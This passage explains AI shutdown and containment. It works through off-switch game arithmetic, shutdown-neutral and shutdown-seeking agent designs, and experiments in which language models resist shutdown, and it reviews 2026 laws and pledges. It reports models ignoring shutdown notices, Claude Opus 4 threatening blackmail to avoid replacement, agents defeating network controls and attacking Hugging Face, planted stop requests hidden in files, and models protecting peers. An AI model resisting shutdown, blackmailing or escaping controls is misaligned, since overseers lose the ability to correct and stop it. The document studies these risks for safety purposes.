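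Suppose the robot believes the action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. Acting alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot does better with a working switch because the human knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't.

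Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. Deferring to a human who is wrong half the time is worth 2, the same as deferring to a coin toss.

The threshold also depends on how sure the robot is. If it becomes 99 per cent confident that the action is good, acting alone is worth 9.7, and deferring is better only if the human errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot with no doubt would defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot can also be confident and wrong, which is when people would most need the switch.

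A fixed error rate is a simplification, because in the original model people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose the human wrongly blocks the good action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the bad action, which is more serious, only 12 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.4, compared with about 4.8 if both error rates were 27 per cent.

The game also assumes that the human has some idea of what the robot is about to do, that there is a single decision, and that the robot can disable the switch without penalty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and a robot that each have private information. A person who cannot see an important fact may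 look to the robot much like one who makes mistakes, so a system that knows far more than its supervisors could have less reason to defer to them.

The most important assumption is that the robot already aims at what is good for people. If it does, the game shows why doubt would make it keep the switch, but not how to give a machine that aim or how to stop the doubt from disappearing as the machine learns.

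### Learning from interruptions

An agent could also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without reasoning about a switch. Imagine a delivery robot that gets a reward of 10 for taking a route through a loading bay and 6 for a longer route along a corridor. Staff stop it in the bay half the time, for safety. Its average reward there falls to 5, so it may learn to use the corridor, where nobody interrupts it.

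In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked which learning methods avoid this. Roughly, they call an agent safely interruptible if it learns in the long run to act as though nobody would interrupt it. Sarsa, a standard method, values a step by what the agent actually did next, including the forced stops, so it values the bay at 5. Q-learning, another standard method, uses the best next step the agent knows of, so it still values the bay at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible under suitable conditions, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

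Their result deals with repeated, temporary interruptions and what an agent learns from them. But a language model has read enough about computers to work out, the first time it sees a shutdown notice, that the shutdown would end its task.

### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, showed in 2024 how hard it is to design an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. His theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, concerns an agent that can leave the button as it is or make a press more or less likely. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it does not care about interfering with the button for its own sake.

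Any such agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. Suppose the coding agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 0, and the button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 5, and reducing the chance to 10 per cent raises that to 9. The agent would still interfere if the two outcomes differed by only a hundredth of a point.

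Thorstad objects that this describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. An urgent request, he argues, is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had disobeyed one. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told. Thornley thinks people will find it difficult both to build agents that always do what we want and to train them specifically not to interfere with a shutdown button.

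Thorstad and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Thorstad wants evidence that agents would resist even an emphatic warning of catastrophe, which the theorem does not provide. Thornley wants a design that stays safe when an agent's other values have gone wrong, which is when an off switch is most useful.

He proposes removing the preference that causes the problem. An agent with "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST) can prefer a good hour's work to a bad one, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for five. This lack of preference is different from indifference. Someone exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays £10 more, but someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in law will probably still be unable to if one pays £10 more. Similarly, a small advantage to staying on need not make a POST agent prefer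 to stay on.

The agent plans separately for each length of time it might run. If the coding agent might run for one hour or five, and blocking the switch would take ten minutes, blocking would leave it with less work done in either case. It ignores that blocking would make the five-hour run more likely, so it continues the repair.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds, small game boards where an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. Pressing a button makes the game last longer. Their reward encourages an agent to vary the length of its games, and they score the result on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where each *p* is the probability of one game length. With two possible lengths, neutrality is at its maximum of 1 when the agent chooses each half the time, and falls to about 0.47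 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

He also objects that neutrality makes an agent less useful. In one of his examples, an agent can extend a two-step game by three steps to collect both coins on the board. An ordinary agent does this every time, but a neutral one does so only about half the time, however many extra coins the longer game offers. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning. An employer would find an agent less useful if it were as likely to abandon a week-long project after a day as to finish it.

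The gridworld results also fall short on safety, since an agent that delays the end of half its games is still interfering with its shutdown. Neutrality discourages an agent from resisting when that would take effort away from its task, but offers much less protection when it wouldn't.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game, in which the machine's uncertainty about what people want gives it a reason to defer to them. One of the paper's conditions is that an agent's preferences about its work and its preferences about shutdown should be independent of each other.

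### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers giving an AI system the main goal of being shut down, with useful work as a secondary goal. He credits Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) and Goldstein and Robinson (2025) with earlier versions of the idea.

A system that seeks its own shutdown would run in an inner sandbox, with a shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger sandbox around both. Designers would make the inner sandbox weak on purpose, so that a system with any ability that worried them could get out and press the button. For instance, they might create a website that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it. The system would do its work unless it gained open access to the web, in which case it would visit the site and end its own run. The system would be trying to set off this alarm, whereas it might try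 to avoid most others.

The goal could go wrong in several ways. An agent might shut itself down by destructive means, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off. If it could not reach the button, it might find it easier to frighten people into pressing it than to do useful work. Conitzer also considers a system that has learned in training to complete every objective. It might delay the shutdown until it had finished its second goal, possibly by making major changes in the world. This is a serious concern for models like OpenAI's research prototype, which the company trained for persistence.

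Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerous system, provided that four conditions hold:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That system escapes and presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

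He calls these assumptions "rather strong" and uses the proof mainly to show what could fail. The first assumption requires designers to think of every dangerous ability in advance. The last depends on people, who may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after its staff found that agents had taken over a server. People might also depend on a system for years before it found a way to switch itself off.

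### Palisade's experiments

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation in the United States, tested in 2025 whether language models would allow a shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would switch the machine off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

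The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs, according to Thorstad. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that o3 resisted in 79 runs in 100 in Palisade's tests. These figures are less surprising than they look, because the models had been told to solve the problems and had not yet been told to permit a shutdown.

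With an instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent, and stating that the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered it to 2 per cent.

The position of the instruction also mattered. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that most models were more likely to resist when the researchers moved it to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. This was unexpected, because the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message, is supposed to carry more authority. Grok 4's rate rose to 97 per cent, according to News Ghana. *The Law of Stop* concludes that even a firm instruction is only one of the things a model weighs. It also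 notes that text in which a model resists does nothing until a program carries it out, which is a good reason to build the shutdown into that program instead of relying on a prompt.

Another of Palisade's results suggests that models may resist shutdown for reasons beyond finishing the task. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted more often when they were also told they would never run again.

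### A wish to survive or a muddled instruction?

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers at Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation. They rebuilt Palisade's test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter standard, counting anything other than going straight ahead with the shutdown as a failure. The table gives the model's results over 1,000 runs of each version.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
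|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it has been wiped | 100% |
| No conflict: the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. These are strong results, but 1,000 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. A one-week replication published by BlueDot concluded that apparent alignment failures sometimes have mundane causes, but left open whether resistance would return under more pressure or with a different shutdown mechanism.

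Gemini's written reasoning fits the explanation. When the model failed to comply, it typically wrote that it needed to finish the maths or save its progress. Its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge, in a third of the failures without a warning and 89 per cent of the failures after a warning. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure a survival drive, though they do not rule one out. They see the test as better evidence of accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

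Palisade's researchers accept much of this. They say they never claimed to have found a general wish to survive, and they too attribute much of the behaviour to a drive to complete tasks. But their own clearest instructions did not eliminate resistance in every model, and Google DeepMind found Palisade's wording less effective than its own. Palisade's researchers add that some prompt can remove almost any behaviour, so finding one does not explain why the behaviour arose. They say they came across the resistance on about their second attempt, without a long search for a prompt.

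A reader of Google DeepMind's post went further, arguing that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is doing just what the coffee argument predicts, and that clear instructions only outweigh that reasoning for now. The reader added that nobody could write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with some task. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a model that recognises that shutdown would interrupt its current task from one that has learned in training a general tendency to preserve itself. The experiment supports the first and gives no particular evidence of the second.

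An agent that resists shutdown to finish a task can do as much damage as one that is trying to survive, but the remedies differ. If the task is the cause, developers can reduce the problem by stating explicitly that shutdown takes priority and testing whether models comply. A general tendency from training, however, might reappear under any instruction that doesn't mention that priority.

In a better-known test by Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company. It read emails saying that a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. News Ghana reports that the model threatened to reveal the affair in about 84 per cent of runs. Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation here, since no one had set a task that required blackmail. But the scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and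 such a convenient secret may have prompted it to act out a role in a story.

### What the models of 2026 do

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) is an attempt to make such tests less artificial. The researchers take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at a chosen point, insert a shutdown request and see how a model responds. The model can use a digital signature to check whether the request comes from its operator. They tested seven models on 150 tasks and recorded sessions, with six versions of the request at ten points in each, for 63,000 trials in all.

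Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with real developers. On Terminal-Bench 2, compliance depended heavily on whether the models could check who was asking.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Wrongly stopped for a planted request, no check |
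|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last column covers stop requests that the researchers hid in files or query results the agent read while working. An agent should ignore these, because otherwise anyone who can edit a file can halt it. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored nearly all of them but also carried on after nearly a quarter of the genuine requests it could not verify. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite. Refusing to stop is therefore sometimes reasonable caution about a message from an unknown sender, and developers can avoid much of this dilemma by giving operators a way to prove who they are.

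Models sometimes failed to shut down even after confirming who had sent the request. In the recorded developer conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. It treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a deadline: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Many models carried on working without giving a reason. A monitor that looked only for open refusals would have missed most of the failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks.

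The rates are far below Palisade's, but the tests are too different to show that models have improved. Biyani and colleagues recorded a model's immediate response and did not let it carry out further commands on the benchmark tasks. They also gave it no chance to prevent a request from being sent. As they point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never making a request would get a perfect score.

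*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents more opportunity to misbehave by placing ten models in realistic office and computing jobs, each with an approved procedure and a forbidden shortcut. In one job, the agent had to finish its analyses before its machine shut down, and it could either ask for more time or interfere with the shutdown. Across all seven jobs, which also involved things like budgets and computing quotas, agents took the forbidden shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases.

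Stressing the importance of success made little difference, but blocking the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut would complete the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. OpenAI's agents had likewise used their message board mostly to discuss tasks that no model had solved. An agent that can report failure and stop has less reason to resist a shutdown than one that must finish its task.

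Some models also protect other models. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* treats this as a stage beyond self-protection and notes that it often appears without any explicit incentive. It could matter wherever a developer relies on one AI system to monitor another, since the monitor might have a reason not to report problems even if nobody was threatening to switch off the monitor itself.

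## What can laws and agreements contain?

Laws can make AI companies report accidents, keep an off switch ready and pay for damage, but they work only on people a government can find and punish. At the start of December 2026, most of the legal duties in force concerned plans and reports. California's governor wanted the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown, and his administration had drafted legislation, but no such law had passed. Agreements among companies were even weaker, because any company could drop its promises whenever it chose.

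### Can a society hold back a technology?

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman uses "containment" to mean a society's ability to control a technology, limit it and, if necessary, shut it down at any stage from research to everyday use. He does not expect one measure to achieve this and proposes ten layers. The first three are technical safety research, audits and chokepoints in the supply of chips. The next four are responsible developers, companies with aims besides profit, government regulation and treaties. The last three are a culture that admits its failures, popular movements, and the work of making all the other layers fit together.

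He argues that rulers and guilds failed to keep out printing presses and mechanical looms because people copy whatever is useful and becomes cheap. His main exception is nuclear weapons, and only a partial one. He concludes that containment looks impossible but that people have to make it possible anyway.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. The basic physics is public, but a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large, conspicuous industrial plant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets inspectors visit such plants, but it also lets members leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

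The US government failed to contain strong encryption. It classed the technology as a munition and restricted its export, but in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could export legally, and people abroad scanned it back into a computer. In 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

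A model's weights are information, like PGP, and a person with a copy can make another for almost nothing. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are about as hard to hide as a uranium plant. Laws therefore have a much better chance of controlling who trains new models than who runs existing ones.

### What the laws in force require

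California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train very large models. The biggest companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and what they do about models that might evade oversight inside the company. They must also send the state their assessments of the risk from using their models internally. Covering internal use is important because a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face, and a law that applied only to released products would not have covered that prototype.

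The duty to report incidents is narrower. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single event. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the reporting duty as limited to deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. The text of the law has one further category, a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably have concluded that a break-in at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, fell outside all of these categories.

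A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). OpenAI's staff first noticed agents using a forbidden internet connection on 26 May. If that had been a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 June, a month before the break-in. For the sighting on 27 June, the 15-day deadline would have been 12 July, during the attack, whereas a 48-hour deadline would have required a report twelve days before the attack began. Shortening the deadline would help, but widening the definition of a reportable incident would help more. Neither change would guarantee a response. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the June activity and let the test continue.

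The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. They must test the models, reduce their risks to society, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

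A Code of Practice explains in more detail how to comply with the Act, and companies may sign it as one way of showing that they do. Every signatory must assess four risks, including loss of control. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, but must still comply with the Act.

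The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which is the stage at which July's attack happened. Signatories to the Code commit to managing risks throughout a model's development, but a company could argue that neither the Act nor the Code covers a prototype it never intends to sell. No court has settled this yet.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI also apply only to services that a company offers to the public, not to models still in the laboratory. They mostly concern what a model produces. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and inform the authorities, who can suspend the service. A separate Chinese safety framework, published in 2025, lists loss of control as a danger, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

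| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | No duty |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission can require withdrawal or recall |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | No fixed number of days | Authorities can suspend a public service |
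| New York RAISE Act | Begins in January 2027 | 72 hours | No duty |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 72 hours | Developers would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Draft legislation | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent | The state could order an immediate shutdown |

CalMatters reports that Illinois also has a law similar to SB 53. There is no comparable federal law. AI companies are not federally required to report dangerous incidents, according to a press release reprinted in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Congress has not passed any of the emergency-shutdown bills before it.

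### California's second attempt at an off switch

California nearly had a shutdown law two years before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of certain powerful models to keep the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The duty covered training runs and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded, which the developer could not shut down. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure, brought in outside auditors, and made companies more clearly liable for harm.

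Several of the largest AI companies fought the bill, and critics feared that it would slow innovation and crush open-source AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* quotes him calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and might give people a false sense of security. The following year he signed SB 53, a compromise that asked companies for information but left out the shutdown duty and the mandatory audits.

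Newsom reversed himself after the summer of 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, refers to agents working together to defeat their companies' security. It gave state officials and outside experts two months to advise on whether the law should require an off switch and whether independent auditors should work inside AI laboratories.

The experts answered on 18 November with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Companies would have to prepare shutdown plans, have someone outside the company verify them, and show that they work. The state could also order an immediate shutdown itself, but according to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, only when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer cannot or will not contain it.

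According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's account of the report, a shutdown plan would cover stopping training, disabling agents and cutting off access. Companies would have to prepare it with the cloud providers that run their models. Outside specialists would test it regularly, including for signs that a model could resist being shut down or copy itself to other servers. A shutdown order would stay in force while a company appealed it in court. Without that rule, a dangerous system might keep running until the case ended.

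Under the same rule, a company that received a mistaken order would have to suspend its service, cutting off its customers, until a judge ruled in its favor. For this reason, the report treats a complete shutdown as a last resort and leaves the first response to the developer. It also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. The state could order OpenAI or Anthropic to disable a stolen or published model, but neither company could do so.

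Another recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap it. The experts wanted the state to hold the power to impose a cap in reserve. A campaign group objects in AI Special Session's *Newsom* that "by the time the danger is clear it may be too late", and wants the cap to start at once. The group is right that a reserve power works only if officials recognise the danger and act in time. But an immediate cap would mean setting a limit now, and nobody has published good evidence on how much automated research is too much. Disclosure would provide some of that evidence.

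Newsom wanted the legislature to pass all this before he left office in January, but by 1 December he was less hopeful. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that he expected his successor, Xavier Becerra, to call any special session, and that he planned another order so that agencies could prepare for laws not yet passed. Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill to pace AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney had proposed one to set safety standards and require evaluations. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

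One ballot initiative listed in the state Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* would create a commission that could issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in an AI system's abilities. A delay would let the state act before a dangerous model exists, instead of having to order a shutdown afterwards.

California's orders would have an unusually large effect because, by the state's own count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. They would have little effect on a company in Beijing. The federal government may also try to block them. A presidential order of December 2025 threatens to override state AI laws, according to the Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but he can ask courts to strike it down or Congress to replace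 it.

### Who can check that a company complies?

Under SB 53, most information about a company comes from the company itself. It writes its own safety framework, assesses its own risks and decides whether an event meets the definition of an incident. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek penalties. Outsiders see much less because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's official summary. The exemption makes sense because a full account of a breach could help the next attacker, but it also prevents other developers from learning from the details. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the only people able to tell the state what a company has left out.

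Two California laws from September 2026 are meant to provide outside checks on AI. SB 813 sets up certification for organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Even on the governor's accelerated timetable, the state will not publish its criteria for the certified organisations until 1 May 2027, and it has until 1 December 2027 to complete the main work on the register (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

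Auditors who depend on the companies may also lose their independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes him and lists the experts' proposed remedies. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence. It might also assign auditors to companies, so that a company could not choose a lenient one. Auditors would still rely on the company for access, as METR's investigators relied on OpenAI for their records of the July attack.

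The state can also check after the fact by suing. On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. Its two claims rest on general California laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which long predate concerns about AI agents.

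According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Still, an investigation with the power to demand answers produced a count about three times the public one. Bonta's office complains that even then it received mostly published material and redacted messages.

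OpenAI disputes the suit's account, and no court has ruled on either side's claims. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office.

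The penalties could be tiny or very large. The state asks for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each proven violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. But courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation, as a California appeal court did in 2022 when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations, and wants a judge to order changes to its practices. Such an order could do more for containment than any fine, because a court could punish OpenAI for breaking it.

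### What do voluntary promises bind companies to?

A company's safety framework commits it to certain precautions as its models become more capable. SB 53 gives such frameworks some legal force, since the state can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own. But the company can rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and would no longer commit to pausing when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a company that holds back alone only gives the lead to a less careful one. That may be true, but it leaves the commitment weakest when competition is most intense.

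OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and stopped more work in September after another agent had got past its network controls. These pauses were costly, and they show that a company can stop when it wants to. But they followed accidents, and OpenAI decided for itself when to start each pause and on what conditions to end it, without needing any outside body to agree that the problem was gone.

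In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and several other leaders endorsed the idea within days. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each laboratory, coordination among companies, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators, which it could do without other companies. Coordination requires its rivals to take part, and endorsements on social media do not bind them to do so.

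Six companies signed the White House Accord of late September 2026, which contains commitments on internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary. A company that withdrew would risk some embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but would face no penalty. The same month, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. The channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it does not limit what either country may build.

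A 2025 public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a much stronger measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signing the statement does not commit anyone to stop work. A draft treaty published the same year by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would set binding limits. It would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A stolen trillion-parameter model could run on a single server with eight comparable chips, which even this strict treaty would leave unmonitored. The treaty is meant to stop people from training more dangerous models, and its threshold is very low for that purpose.

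Promises to pause tend to fail without enforcement. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if both carry on. If only one pauses, it gains nothing and its rival gains 4. Whatever the other does, each company gains 1 more by carrying on, so both carry on and gain 1 each instead of 3.

Now suppose that inspectors catch each violation with probability *q*, and that a company pays a penalty *F* if it is caught. The average penalty for a violation is then *qF*, so pausing is better whenever *qF* is more than 1. Inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations if the penalty is 2, but only a little more than one in ten if it is 10. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak inspection to some extent, and thorough inspection can make up for light penalties. But the voluntary agreements of 2026 have no penalty, which no rate of detection can make up for.

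These numbers apply only if both companies want the agreement to succeed. If one of them thinks it can win outright, or doesn't believe the technology is dangerous, its gain from carrying on may be far larger than 1. Reputation can discourage cheating, because a company that expects to negotiate with the same rivals for years has more to lose by cheating than it would in a single round.

### How much time does holding one model back buy?

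Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. This puts a rough limit on how much time a government gains by restricting one company's model. If a government forbids a company from releasing a new model for a year and the lag stays at four months, anyone can download a model of similar ability for the last eight months of the ban. If the government acts only after the model has been on sale for two months, a similar open-weight model will be available two months later.

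Competing closed models shorten this delay further. If another company sells a comparable model a month later, customers have waited only a month. That company can still monitor its model, refuse dangerous requests and turn it off, so this kind of spread is less serious than the publication of weights, which nobody can reliably recall.

The legal timetable is slower than this lag. By about 18 January 2027, four months after Newsom signed his September order, open-weight models should match the best closed models that were on sale when he signed it. California will publish its criteria for outside verifiers more than three months after that, and may not finish its register of auditors until the following December.

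The four-month lag is an average based largely on standard tests, and it could mislead in either direction. An open-weight model that matches a closed one on a test may do worse on long, messy jobs such as a real cyberattack. Developers also sometimes train open-weight models on the answers of closed ones, so withholding a leading model could lengthen the lag. On the other hand, a company may have used a model internally for months before selling it. If the ability to do harm appears first in an unreleased model, the public lag doesn't measure the danger inside the company.

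A lag of a few months can still be useful. A company that finds its new model unusually good at breaking into software could give defenders access first, so they could fix the worst flaws before attackers had the same help. Defenders would have to move faster than some makers of AI sandboxes, who took more than 471 days to adopt a repaired version of the engine they depended on, nearly four times that lag.

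### Competition and the supply of chips

Competition could defeat restraint even if no one is reckless. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge, although its leaders talk about the danger more than almost anyone. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, pointing to competition from China. A government may also hesitate to order a shutdown that would damage its own budget. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI-related companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus.

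Some people in the industry also doubt that holding the technology back is the right aim. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have argued for spreading AI widely so that society can build up its defences, just as better roads and seat-belt laws made cars safer without stopping people from driving. The comparison suits familiar dangers that cause many separate accidents, because society can learn from each one. It is less reassuring about an accident too large to recover from. Governments also required licences, inspections and insurance for cars, which are closer to what California is proposing than to voluntary promises.

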